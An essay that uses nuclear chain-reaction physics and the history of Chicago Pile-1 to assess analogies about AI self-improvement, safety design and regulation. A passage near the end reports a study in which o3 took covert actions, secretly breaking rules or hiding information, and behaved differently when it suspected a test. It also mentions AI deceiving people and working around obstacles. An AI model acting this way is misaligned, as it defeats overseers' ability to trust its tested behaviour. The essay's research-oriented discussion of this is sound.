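# Nuclear reactor analogies for AI: criticality, runaway feedback and engineered reliability

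## How a chain reaction works, and the three comparisons with AI

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence often compare advanced AI to a nuclear reactor, in three different ways. Some liken AI that helps build better AI to a neutron chain reaction, in which each event sets off the next. Others point to reactors whose own physics slows them when they run too hot, and ask whether anyone could build AI with the same kind of restraint. A third group points to nuclear regulators, who make a reactor's owner show that a serious accident is very unlikely, and asks whether AI companies should have to do the same. Much of the argument depends on the details of how neutrons multiply, which take little more than school arithmetic to follow.

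### Fission and the multiplication factor

A reactor gets its heat from fission, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. In most reactors that nucleus is uranium-235, a form of uranium that makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. When a neutron, an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei, strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can break into two lighter fragments, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. Those neutrons can split more nuclei, which release more neutrons, and so on.

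Most neutrons released by fission never split another nucleus. Some escape the reactor, and others are absorbed by steel, water or uranium-238, the common form of uranium, which seldom splits. Newly released neutrons also move too fast to split uranium-235 efficiently, so designers surround the fuel with a moderator, a material of light atoms, such as water or graphite, that slows neutrons through repeated collisions. The coolant, usually water, carries the heat away to drive a turbine. In the most common type of power reactor, the same water is both moderator and coolant. Control rods contain boron, hafnium or another material that readily absorbs neutrons. Operators push the rods in to reduce the number of neutrons available to cause fission and pull them out to increase it.

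These gains and losses determine the neutron multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. The International Atomic Energy Agency's training text *Introduction to Water Cooled Reactor Theory with the Micro-Physics Simulator Lite Edition* (2019) follows one batch of neutrons through the whole cycle. The batch starts with 1,400 fast neutrons, and a few extra fissions by fast neutrons raise the count to 1,540. Then 31 leak out, the fuel captures 167 without splitting while they slow down, and two more escape afterwards, which leaves 1,340. Of these, only 696 are absorbed in the fuel, and the fissions they cause release 1,400 new neutrons. Because the count is back where it started, k is 1 and the reactor is critical. This is the normal running state for a reactor, although "critical" suggests an emergency in everyday speech. A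 reactor is subcritical when k is below 1 and supercritical when k is above 1.

Since each generation is k times as large as the one before, n generations multiply the starting number by k to the power n:

N = N₀ × kⁿ

If k is 1.01, the number of neutrons grows by a factor of 2.7 in a hundred generations and about 21,000 in a thousand. If k is 0.99, roughly one neutron is left after a thousand generations for every 23,000 at the start. Engineers often express the distance from criticality as reactivity, (k − 1)/k, which is zero in a critical reactor and positive in a supercritical one.

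### Amplification below criticality

The formula above leaves out the neutrons that always arrive from sources other than the chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's team started up the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, in December 1942 without a special neutron source. According to *Piles of piles* (2020), cosmic rays and occasional spontaneous fission were enough to start it.

Suppose such a source adds S neutrons in every generation while k stays below 1. The newest batch counts in full, the previous batch survives as S × k, the one before that as S × k², and so on. The total is S(1 + k + k² + ...). There is a shortcut to the sum. Once the level N has settled, each generation must consist of k × N neutrons from fission plus S from the source, so N = kN + S, and therefore

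N = S / (1 − k)

At k = 0.5 the number of neutrons in the reactor settles at twice the source, and at k = 0.9 it settles at ten times the source. The US Department of Energy's *Subcritical Multiplication Factor* (1993) gives the total for each generation with a source of 100 neutrons and k = 0.6. The total rises from 100 to 160, 196, 218 and 231, reaches 250 by the tenth generation, and stays there.

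Halving the gap between k and 1 doubles the final level. The final level is 100 times S when k is 0.99 and 1,000 times S when k is 0.999, although the reactor takes more generations to reach it. When k is exactly 1, the level never settles, because the source adds another S each generation and nothing offsets it. Above 1, growth is exponential and the source's contribution soon becomes negligible.

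A process described as "feeding on itself" can amplify its input greatly without running away, because a runaway requires k to exceed 1. In a reactor that multiplies its source tenfold, the chain reaction feeds on itself, but it stops growing on its own and dies out if the source is removed.

### Prompt and delayed neutrons

The speed of a chain reaction depends on how long each generation lasts. Nearly all fission neutrons are prompt, meaning they come out at the moment of fission. In a water-cooled reactor, they slow down and are absorbed in roughly a ten-thousandth of a second, according to the IAEA text. If they were the only neutrons, nobody could run a reactor by hand. In an example from the *Lecture 17 notes* for an engineering course at Brigham Young University, with a neutron lifetime of 0.00021 seconds and k at 1.001, power rises 117-fold in one second, which the notes describe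 as "far too rapid to control".

Reactors are manageable because a small fraction of the neutrons are delayed. Some fission fragments are unstable and emit a neutron only when they decay, which takes from a fraction of a second to a minute or more. For uranium-235, these delayed neutrons are about 0.65% of the total, and their average delay is 12.6 seconds. This raises the average generation time to 0.08 seconds (0.0065 × 12.6), about 800 times the figure for prompt neutrons alone.

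The average does not show the mechanism. When k = 1.0006, about 993.5 of every thousand neutrons are prompt, so the prompt neutrons alone multiply by 0.9935 × 1.0006, or about 0.994, each generation. Because this is below 1, each burst of prompt fissions dies away, as in the subcritical reactor above. The delayed neutrons act as the outside source, with an amplification of about 170. The chain reaction as a whole is growing, but it cannot grow faster than the delayed neutrons appear.

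The speed of this growth is usually measured by the reactor period, the time in which power grows by a factor of e, or 2.718. Power doubles in 0.69 of a period. The period is roughly the average generation time divided by the reactivity. For k = 1.0006 this gives 0.082/0.0006, or 137 seconds, and a doubling time of 95 seconds. The IAEA's more accurate formula gives a doubling time of 68 to 85 seconds, depending on the decay rate one assumes for the fission fragments.

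Accounts of Chicago Pile-1 usually give a k of 1.0006 and a doubling time of two minutes. The two figures are slightly inconsistent, since a two-minute doubling corresponds to a k of 1.0004 or 1.0005 on these formulas, but both imply a doubling time of a minute or two.

If all the neutrons were prompt and k were still 1.0006, power would double every 0.12 seconds using the IAEA's neutron lifetime of 0.0001 seconds, or every 0.24 seconds using the Brigham Young figure. Neither lifetime is for a graphite pile, where neutrons travel for longer before something absorbs them, but even a lifetime ten times the IAEA's would give a doubling time of little more than a second. Fourteen doublings, which multiply power about 16,000 times, take 28 minutes at two minutes each but less than two seconds at 0.12 seconds each.

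A real reactor becomes prompt critical when its prompt neutrons can sustain the chain reaction without the delayed ones, which then no longer protect it. This happens when 0.9935 × k reaches 1, at a k of about 1.0065. The margin is narrow and changes as the fuel ages. In an IAEA example, the delayed share falls from 0.70% in fresh fuel to 0.54% in old fuel, because plutonium builds up and yields fewer delayed neutrons. Designers and operators therefore keep reactors well below prompt criticality. The reactors that existed by early 1945 all ran on delayed neutrons, as *Critical Assemblies* (2021) recounts, whereas a nuclear weapon has to work above prompt criticality, where the neutron population doubles in a small fraction of a second.

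A reactor that becomes prompt critical may explode, in the sense that steam and molten fuel can burst it open and scatter radioactive material over a wide area, but it does not detonate like an atomic bomb. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares blur this distinction in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on the danger of advanced AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, when they write that a reactor taken 0.65 per cent further "explodes". The fuel of an ordinary power reactor contains only a few per cent of uranium-235, and its chain reaction depends on slow neutrons. The Brigham Young notes put the lifetime of neutrons in fast-neutron reactors at about a ten-millionth of a second, some 2,000 times shorter than in slow-neutron reactors. A bomb uses fast neutrons in highly concentrated material, so it releases an enormous amount of energy before it has time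 to fly apart. In a power reactor, the slower chain reaction gives the fuel time to heat up, melt and scatter, and the water time to boil. These changes destroy the arrangement that kept k above 1 after only a tiny share of the uranium has split. Prompt criticality determines how quickly power rises, but the total energy released depends on what stops the rise.

### What the comparisons with AI claim

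Three terms from AI recur below. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Alignment is the effort to make an AI system act according to human values and intentions. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research.

The growth comparison concerns recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky (2008) made it in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, during a long public debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He retold the story of Fermi's pile and stressed that a k of 0.9994 and a k of 1.0006 are almost the same but lead to very different results. He then suggested looking at a self-improving AI from a long way back and asking for its "average neutron multiplication factor". His point is that a process can look tame through many small additions and then, after one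 more of the same size, run away faster than the people who assembled it can react.

Yudkowsky did not expect an AI to follow the smooth, calculable exponential of a uranium pile, because a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice and each step needs a new invention. People who repeat the comparison tend to drop this caveat. In the comments, one reader pointed out that Fermi had a precise model, which predicted that the change would come between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile, while Yudkowsky was offering a general warning that Hanson's forecasts might fail. Another, more sympathetic reader granted that the warning had no mathematical model behind it and that the story showed only that a takeoff was plausible.

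*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* builds its argument on that weakness. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the safety of the 1942 experiment to Fermi's understanding of the pile, and say that nobody understands AI even a fraction as well. They argue that if experts can't agree on where the threshold is, we should worry more, not less. This is a fair answer to someone who finds expert disagreement reassuring, but it doesn't show that AI research has such a threshold. The reactor story can't show that either, because the threshold in uranium comes from the properties of uranium.

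People also confuse the growth comparison with the sudden jump in explosive power that nuclear weapons brought. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, notes that in 1940 nobody had ever made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and that by 1945 the best one was 4,500 times as potent. The jump came from switching the energy source from chemical bonds to atomic nuclei, with no intermediate step. Grace sees no obvious counterpart in AI. Yudkowsky was comparing AI to the behaviour of a single pile as it passes criticality, and the sudden arrival of nuclear weapons is not evidence for or against that comparison.

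The comparison based on self-limitation concerns what holds a reaction back. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in passing that Fermi knew how to proportion the graphite and uranium so that the reaction would slow if the pile overheated. This is an example of reactivity feedback, in which a change in power alters k. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) compares AI development with the history of reactor design. Early reactor designers concentrated on producing energy, then added devices to control inherently weak designs. At Chernobyl in 1986 the added devices failed, and engineers turned to reactors that are safe by design. Aydin and colleagues place AI developers at the earlier stage, because they first train a model on a vast amount of text and only afterwards train it to behave well, and users get around the second layer rather easily. They propose rewriting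 the training text so that the model is exposed to human values from the start of training, for instance by presenting the text as the experiences of a single narrator who learns from a kindly teacher.

However, a system can be safe by design without being self-limiting. In a reactor with the right feedback, rising temperature itself reduces reactivity. The proposal by Aydin and colleagues would make an AI system's good behaviour harder to remove, but it would not make the system slow down as it grew more powerful, and they concede that it may well not be a complete solution. A forum post, *Safe AIs through engineering principles*, describes a trade-off that applies to both kinds of safety. Engineers could build a reactor that always ran on the edge of an accident, and it would be lighter, simpler and better performing than the ones they do build. They give up that performance for a safety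 margin, and an AI company would presumably have to give something up too.

The reliability comparison draws little on the physics of chain reactions. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) compares a reactor meltdown to a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. It deliberately sets aside the nuclear arms race, because critics had objected that nuclear weapons involve central control and clear physical limits that AI lacks. It aims to apply the safety case to AI, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* is more combative. It asks why AI companies resist nuclear-level rigour for the products they already sell if they believe those products are forerunners of a technology that could cause human extinction.

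*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) takes defence in depth, which means placing several independent safeguards one behind another, as a useful model for AI. But many of the specific nuclear measures don't carry over. A reactor can have a second pump in case the first fails, but software offers fewer chances for such duplication. AI systems can also fail in more varied ways than reactors, and it is harder to estimate how likely their safeguards are to fail. That last difficulty is serious because probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers use to estimate how often accidents will happen, requires those probabilities.

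### When an analogy supports a conclusion

An analogy between reactors and AI supports a conclusion about AI only if the cause that produces the result in reactors is also present in AI. Reactors and AI are alike in some ways and different in many others, so counting the similarities doesn't show whether the conclusion holds.

A chain reaction can keep growing because each fission happens in nearly the same conditions as the last. Uranium nuclei are interchangeable and plentiful, so the thousandth generation multiplies by about the same k as the first, at least until heat changes the reactor. For AI to grow in the same way, each improvement would have to lead, on average, to at least one more of equal worth, even as the easy improvements run out. Yudkowsky's caveat about new inventions concerns this condition. Reactors that limit themselves do so through a physical link between temperature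 and k, which works whether or not anyone is paying attention. The reliability figures are based on components whose failures engineers have been able to observe and count.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) suggests that similarity is not the only test of the analogy. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and found that authors often use the analogy in ways that do not depend on a close match. They use it to describe strategic rivalry, to warn about policies that failed, and to make ambitious proposals more respectable, since governments once seriously discussed handing dangerous nuclear work to an international body. Hatz also counts it as a lesson when authors find that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

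That seems right but incomplete. None of these uses is a prediction about how AI will behave, and the test above applies only to predictions. But to find out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI, someone still has to work out why it succeeded for reactors or bombs, which is the same inquiry into causes. The objections Hatz collects need sorting in this way too. Critics say that AI is a general-purpose technology, is hard to detect, and is developed by private companies. Those differences matter a good deal for treaties and inspections but have almost no bearing on whether AI research has a k above 1.

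## Chicago Pile-1: controlled by theory worked out in advance

Yudkowsky and Soares say Chicago Pile-1 ran safely because Fermi understood it. How well the history supports this claim depends on what his team knew before 2 December 1942 and how they had learned it.

### Measuring k in piles too small to run

When physicists at Columbia University began measuring k in July 1941, nobody knew whether it could reach 1 with natural uranium, because impurities in the uranium and graphite might absorb too many neutrons. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), which reprints a 1946 history based on interviews with the participants, along with recollections by Enrico and Laura Fermi, reports thirty experimental subcritical piles before the final one.

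*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952), a technical report that stayed secret until 1951, describes the "exponential piles" that the team used to determine k. Each was a column about 2.5 metres square and 3 metres tall, with lumps of uranium spaced through graphite as in the planned pile. The team put neutron sources near the bottom and measured how quickly the number of neutrons fell with height. Fission replaces some of the lost neutrons, so the better an arrangement multiplies them, the more slowly their number falls. From the rate of fall, the team calculated the k that the same arrangement would have if it were infinitely large, so that no neutrons leaked out.

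They got a k of 1.032 for uranium oxide in one brand of graphite, 1.039 for the same oxide in a purer brand, and about 1.07 for uranium metal in the best graphite they had. Changing the graphite supplier therefore altered k by 0.7%, slightly more than the gap between criticality and prompt criticality.

Theory and measurement went on side by side that autumn. *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile* (2008) lists a lecture by Fermi on 23 September about the meaning of k, one a week later about measuring it in exponential piles, and one on 7 October about the effect of delayed neutrons. So eight weeks before the pile ran, he had explained to colleagues how delayed neutrons would make it controllable.

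### Finding the critical layer

A small pile leaks a larger share of its neutrons than a large one, so the builders needed to know how large theirs had to be for k to reach 1. They planned a rough sphere of about 75 layers. In case that was too small, they hung a balloon-cloth tent around it so they could pump out the air, which absorbs neutrons. Before the structure was half complete, measurements showed that it would go critical sooner than planned, and they never used the tent.

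Those measurements relied on the formula for a subcritical pile's neutron level, S/(1 − k). The reciprocal of that level is proportional to 1 − k, so it falls to zero when k reaches 1. Physicists can plot the reciprocal as the pile grows and extend the line to zero to find the critical size before they build to it. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems During the Manhattan Project* (2021) credits Fermi with establishing the method and notes that physicists in Nevada still use a similar one to assemble fissile material.

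Every night the crew left an indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. Since the count would rise somewhat in a larger pile even without a rise in k, Fermi corrected for size by dividing the square of the pile's effective radius by the count. Some of his results were:

| Layers in place | Neutron count per minute | Radius² divided by count |
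|---|---|---|
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 41 | 850 | 98 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

Between layers 51 and 54, the last column falls by 15.5, or about 5.2 per layer. At that rate, the remaining 9.5 would reach zero after another 1.8 layers, which puts criticality at layer 55.8. The plain reciprocal of the count, without the correction for size, gives 55.7. Earlier pairs give lower answers because the curve flattens as it approaches zero. Layers 47 and 51 give 54.7, and layers 36 and 41 give between 50 and 51. This error was on the cautious side because the builders would have expected criticality too early. Fermi's curve reached zero at about layer 56, and the crew stopped at 57.

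They also took care not to reach criticality by accident. Well before layer 56, they put strips of cadmium, a strong neutron absorber, into slots in the pile. They removed the strips once a day to check their progress.

### The run of 2 December 1942

The crew laid the last layer on the evening of 1 December. Two of Fermi's group leaders, Walter Zinn and Herbert Anderson, took measurements and were certain that the pile would go critical once the rods came out. They had agreed not to start it without Fermi, so they locked the rods and waited until morning.

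Every other rod had been withdrawn, and only the one handled by George Weil, a young physicist, kept the pile well below criticality. At 10:37 Fermi told him to pull it to the 13-foot mark. The counters clicked faster, and Fermi pointed to the place on the chart where the pen would level off. A few minutes later it did. Weil moved the rod several more times before 11:30, and each time the count rose and then settled where Fermi had predicted using the same formula.

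At 11:35 an automatic safety rod slammed into the pile because somebody had set its trip point too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. In the afternoon Weil drew the control rod out another foot at 2:50 and six inches at 3:20, and the count levelled off again. At 3:25 he drew it out one more foot. Fermi told Arthur Compton, the head of the project, that this time the trace would "climb and continue to climb". Over the next few minutes he worked out the rate of growth three times on his slide rule. The rate stayed constant, so he announced that the curve was exponential. At 3:53 he called for the emergency rod, and Zinn put it in.

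The usual summary of the run, that it lasted 28 minutes and the neutron level doubled every two minutes, is doubtful. A footnote in the Department of Energy history gives 3:36 as the official time of criticality, which leaves only 17 minutes if the run ended at 3:53. Fermi reported that the automatic safety device ended the run, and that the neutron level doubled about once a minute with all the cadmium out. He also gave a "relaxation time" of about two minutes. If he meant the time in which the level grows by a factor of e, later writers may have mistaken that figure for the doubling time. A doubling time of a little over a minute also fits the reported k of 1.0006 better. Seventeen minutes at that rate would give 12 to 15 doublings, so the often-quoted 16,000-fold rise could still be about right.

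The pile reached only half a watt, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, and ten days later the team ran it at about 200 watts. It was easy to control because the relaxation time was about four hours when the rod was a centimetre from its critical position. The team had built an automatic regulator but hardly used it. An operator could hold the power steady by moving the rod a centimetre or two now and then, mostly to allow for changes in air pressure.

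### Understanding and safeguards

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* emphasizes the precautions the experiment lacked. The pile stood under a sports ground in a major city, without a containment building. Compton never asked the university's president for permission, because the president would have had to refuse. Young high school dropouts waiting for the draft did much of the stacking. Yudkowsky and Soares credit understanding, not "safety theater", with averting disaster. They argue that without someone like Fermi, inspectors examining the mysterious warm bricks would have achieved very little.

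But they leave out most of the experiment's safeguards. Besides Weil's rod, there was an automatic rod that the instruments could trigger, and a weighted rod hanging from a rope, which the physicist Norman Hilberry stood ready to cut with an axe. Three men waited on a platform above the pile, ready to flood it with a cadmium solution. Everyone had rehearsed. Any one of the cadmium strips was enough to make the pile subcritical. The Department of Energy's technical information office, OSTI, calls these precautions "a strange combination of the high-tech and the ad hoc", which is fair, but there were several and they worked in different ways.

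The Chicago team still needed safeguards, but because they understood the reaction, they knew that anything that absorbs enough neutrons would work. A weaker version of the argument still holds, which is that a safeguard designed without knowing what drives the process may do nothing, and an inspector has no way to tell.

### How narrow the margin was

Yudkowsky and Soares also stress that a difference of only 0.65% in k separated success from disaster. They suggest that AI could pose the same kind of problem, because systems might be of little use until just before they become lethal.

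However, how narrow a margin is depends on the size of the steps people take and the accuracy of their instruments. The 57th layer, about one layer past critical, raised k to only 1.0006. At that rate, the crew would have needed roughly ten more layers to reach prompt criticality with all the cadmium out, and they were measuring every day. The same 0.65% margin would have been dangerously narrow for someone adding uranium by the truckload without a neutron counter.

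Passing the margin doesn't by itself destroy a reactor either. *Critical Assemblies* describes the Dragon experiment at Los Alamos in early 1945, in which physicists studied a chain reaction sustained by prompt neutrons alone, and some research reactors now routinely pulse past prompt criticality. Yudkowsky and Soares would be right to expect a pile to be wrecked if it had nothing to bring k back down quickly.

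A more serious problem for their account is that the accuracy did not come from theory. After the run, Fermi compared the pile's critical size with the size predicted from the exponential piles, and concluded that those experiments had underestimated k by 0.003 or 0.004, about half the margin. A team that trusted the earlier figures and built straight to a predicted k of 1.0006 could have ended up near 1.004, which is still below prompt criticality but high enough for power to double every few seconds. The team avoided this error by measuring the pile itself as it grew. They knew from theory which quantity mattered, what would happen when it passed 1 and why they would have time to react, but they needed measurements to find exactly where the threshold was.

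### Effects that appeared only at higher power

The Chicago experiment also didn't settle everything the builders of working reactors needed to know. On 1 December 1942, the day before the pile ran, General Leslie Groves, director of the Manhattan Project, wrote to du Pont authorising a full-scale plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, based on the pile. The first large reactor there, the B Reactor, started up in late September 1944. Within a day its power had fallen and the chain reaction had stopped, although the operators kept pulling out control rods to sustain it. Some hours later the reaction started again, then faded once more.

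John Wheeler and Fermi traced the trouble to xenon-135, which absorbs slow neutrons more readily than any other known nucleus. Fission produces iodine-135, which decays into xenon-135 with a half-life of under seven hours. The xenon accumulates and pushes k below 1. Once the reactor has stopped, the xenon decays with a half-life of about nine hours, and the reactor can run again until more builds up. The effect depends on the rate of fission. Chicago Pile-1, running at half a watt, and the subcritical piles tested k accurately with hardly any fission going on, so they made far too little xenon for anyone to notice.

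The B Reactor recovered because du Pont's engineers had given it 2,004 fuel channels instead of the 1,500 in the physicists' design. Fuel in the extra channels raised k enough to overcome the xenon. The engineers had added the channels because they did not trust the calculations to be complete, not because they had xenon in mind.

Xenon at least reduced k, whereas an unexpected effect in the 1954 Castle Bravo test of a hydrogen bomb increased the yield. The designers expected the lithium-7 in the fuel to be practically inert, but it contributed to the fusion reaction, and the bomb yielded about 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6. (*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* rounds this up to three times the prediction.) Yudkowsky and Soares treat Fermi as a hero, but they cite this case and admit that he could have been wrong. They also admit that he avoided many of the complications of useful reactors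 by running at low power. An unknown effect that raised k as the neutrons multiplied could have taken the pile past prompt criticality before anyone had time to act.

That concession matters for the comparison with AI because even the field with the best theory and the most careful tests encountered two effects that appeared only at full scale. One was manageable because it acted in the safe direction and there was spare capacity. The other exposed islanders and a fishing crew to heavy fallout.

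### What AI developers have instead of subcritical piles

Steven Adler says in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nuclear scientists know the multiplication factor, k, at which a reaction grows out of control, whereas nobody knows the corresponding threshold for AI. Adler used to work at OpenAI and finds the book's warning broadly persuasive, though he is less certain than its authors. Physicists could locate the threshold using a subcritical pile because k governs behaviour on both sides of it and they could infer k from the neutron count. AI developers have several ways to learn about a model they haven't yet built, but none gives them a measurable quantity that governs behaviour on both sides of the threshold.

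Scaling laws are AI's closest counterpart in form to the theory behind Chicago Pile-1. They are formulas fitted to small models that predict how a larger model's error will fall as its developers add computing power and data. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an accurate forecast of the finished model's error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. This error measures how badly a model predicts text, and there is no known value at which a model becomes dangerous. Predicting what a model can do is harder. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed published data and found that performance on particular tasks followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes to the experimental set-up could alter the trend completely.

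Developers can also study how existing models behave and assume that the next will be similar. Researchers from Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, and OpenAI tried this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or hiding information, and cut the rate of such actions in their tests from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the laboratory, a problem the Chicago physicists did not face because uranium does not change its behaviour when it is being tested.

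Interpretability researchers look inside a model for the computations that produce its answers. Their work comes closest to the kind of understanding that Yudkowsky and Soares admire in Fermi, but it is still patchy. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how one of the company's models did mental arithmetic and planned rhymes, but the researchers got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Interpretability also describes a model that already exists. To forecast the next one, researchers would need to know which of these mechanisms persist in larger models, just as the Chicago team knew that a larger pile would obey the same equation.

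### Whether weaker systems can teach enough

Yudkowsky and Soares think these gaps matter because researchers can test their methods only in the period they call "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction. The methods then have to work the first time in what they call "after", when an AI could succeed if it tried.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected to an earlier version of this argument in 2022. He accused Yudkowsky of moving from the claim that alignment has to work on the first critical try to the much stronger claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano expected such experiments to give a lot of feedback about what works, as they do in ordinary research and development. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, added that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at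 it, which would give researchers some chances to try again. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly argued that people can still learn from failures that don't end in extinction.

Yudkowsky replied in 2026 that he had never denied that people can learn from weaker systems, but he questions whether they can learn enough. One of his examples is Mars Observer, a spacecraft that NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was propellant vapour that leaked past a valve and built up in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness. NASA had flown earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers, and knew the relevant physics, but still missed the fault. He argues that the difference between the test and the real thing will be larger with AI, because people can only safely risk failure in experiments on systems that can't kill them. He compares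 this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion.

I think Yudkowsky is right that there is a gap and that a clever testing scheme doesn't remove it. But his examples don't show how large the gap is, which is mostly what he and Christiano disagree about. The nuclear cases support both sides. Fermi's experiments with subcritical piles gave him nearly all the information he needed to run a pile at half a watt, but none about xenon.

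The 2025 experiments with o3 don't settle the matter either. As Marks expected, researchers caught and reduced deceptive behaviour in a system far too weak to do the damage Yudkowsky fears. The models' awareness of being tested is closer to the problem of the ten-dollar loan, because it makes a good result less informative in the cases where people most want to rely on it. AI developers could at least copy Fermi's habit of predicting where the pen would stop, by publishing forecasts of a new model's behaviour and then reporting how far off they were. A run of accurate forecasts would strengthen Christiano's case for models somewhat more capable than today's, but it would do less to reassure Yudkowsky about a model that can recognise a test and change its behaviour in response.

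## Whether AI research multiplies itself as neutrons do

Fermi could forecast his pile's behaviour because its k depended on the properties of uranium and graphite, which he could measure in advance. Mathematicians were already asking whether machine intelligence has a similar number when there was little machine intelligence to measure. Turing (1950), in the paper that introduced his test for machine intelligence, compared a mind to an atomic pile and an idea to a neutron entering from outside. He thought most human minds were subcritical, producing on average less than one idea in reply to each idea put to them, while a few were supercritical and could build a whole theory from one idea. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical too, but conceded that the comparison was not a convincing argument.

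Turing was writing about ideas inside one mind. John von Neumann applied a similar thought to machines that build machines, in work published in 1966, after his death. He described a "critical size" above which automata could produce others more complex and capable than themselves, so that the process became explosive. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, gave the best-known version in 1965. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

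Good called this outcome unquestionable, but he did not address how much better each machine would be than the one before. The philosopher David Chalmers later identified this as the key issue. For an explosion to occur, each gain in intelligence must produce a comparable gain in the systems that the improved system can design, which is close to requiring that k be at least 1.

### Yudkowsky's question and Hanson's answer

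*Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, where Yudkowsky asked his 2008 question about an AI's k, distinguishes cycles from cascades. In a cycle the same step repeats, as it does in a pile, while in a cascade one thing leads to something different, as farming led to trade, debt records and eventually writing. Given his caveat about new inventions, self-improvement looks more like a cascade, so any k for it would be an average over very different events. Yudkowsky also remarked that economists rarely measure how many discoveries it takes to produce another, since discoveries have no common unit. Readers pointed him to endogenous growth theory, a branch of economics that does study this, and the models described below come from it.

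In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) sorted the possible answers by their metaphorical k. If k is below 1, an AI's work on itself brings ever smaller gains and the process fizzles. If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up economic growth gradually. If even the "prompt" k is far above 1, an AI improves itself very quickly by rewriting its software or acquiring more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. He said he was using the pile only as a simple process to start from, not arguing by analogy.

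He attributed the middle position to Robin Hanson, though he noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description. On this view, scientists and engineers have been reinvesting their discoveries for decades, and the world economy has still grown at a roughly steady exponential rate. No single AI would matter much in an economy of seven billion people, so progress in AI would continue to depend mainly on everyone else. Although this is the cautious position, Hanson forecast that the economy would eventually double in somewhere between a month and a year.

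Yudkowsky replies that people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in larger or faster brains, whereas an AI could, which would make past growth a poor guide. This is a fair point, but it shows only that history doesn't settle the matter in Hanson's favour. Hanson's premise about a single AI looks weaker now. A company that can train a frontier model can probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it on the same computers, according to Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It therefore makes sense to compare the whole population of copies with the rest of the economy.

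### What corresponds to the fuel

In Grace's description of the parallel, people add intelligence to a pile of intelligence, and little happens until the pile reaches a critical level. Improvements then set off further improvements, and the pile grows much faster than it did when people were building it.

One objection raised in online discussions of the analogy is that a pile has two variables, while the simplest accounts of self-improvement have one. In a pile, the amount of uranium sets the multiplication factor k, and the number of neutrons is the quantity that runs away. Adding neutrons does not make the pile more likely to go critical. In those accounts of self-improvement, intelligence has to both set the growth rate and be the quantity that grows. Fire might be a better comparison, since a fire either has enough heat to keep itself going or goes out.

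The objection works against Grace's picture, but partial automation supplies the missing variable. The share of AI research that AI can do without people could correspond to the uranium, and the amount of research getting done to the neutrons. People raise that share gradually, much as the crew in Chicago added layers to the pile. But unlike neutrons, which don't add layers, AI research can itself raise the share, so a laboratory could pass a threshold without anyone deciding to take the last step. Another difference, which Yudkowsky mentions, is that an AI pursuing a goal may look for ways around an obstacle, whereas uranium won't push a control rod back out.

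### A growth model without k

Eth and Davidson use a returns parameter, r, instead of k. They consider a case in which AI does all AI research and the stock of computer chips is fixed, so only software can improve. Software includes algorithms, training data and whatever else makes AI better on the same chips. It has "doubled" when the same chips can do twice as much research, either by running twice as many copies of the AI or by running better ones. The parameter r is the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort, meaning all the research ever done in the field, doubles.

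If S is the level of software and R is cumulative research, the model has two parts:

S grows in proportion to Rʳ, and the speed of research grows in proportion to S.

To double S, researchers have to multiply R by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the AI workforce is also twice as productive as it was during the previous doubling, so the time needed changes by half that factor:

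time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 0.7, for example, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research as the last. A workforce that is twice as productive therefore takes 1.35 times as long to complete it. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Research needed, relative to last doubling | Time needed, relative to last doubling | Course of growth |
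|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 1.35 | Five doublings in ten months, then slower |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | One doubling every month |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | Ten doublings in six months, infinite after nine |
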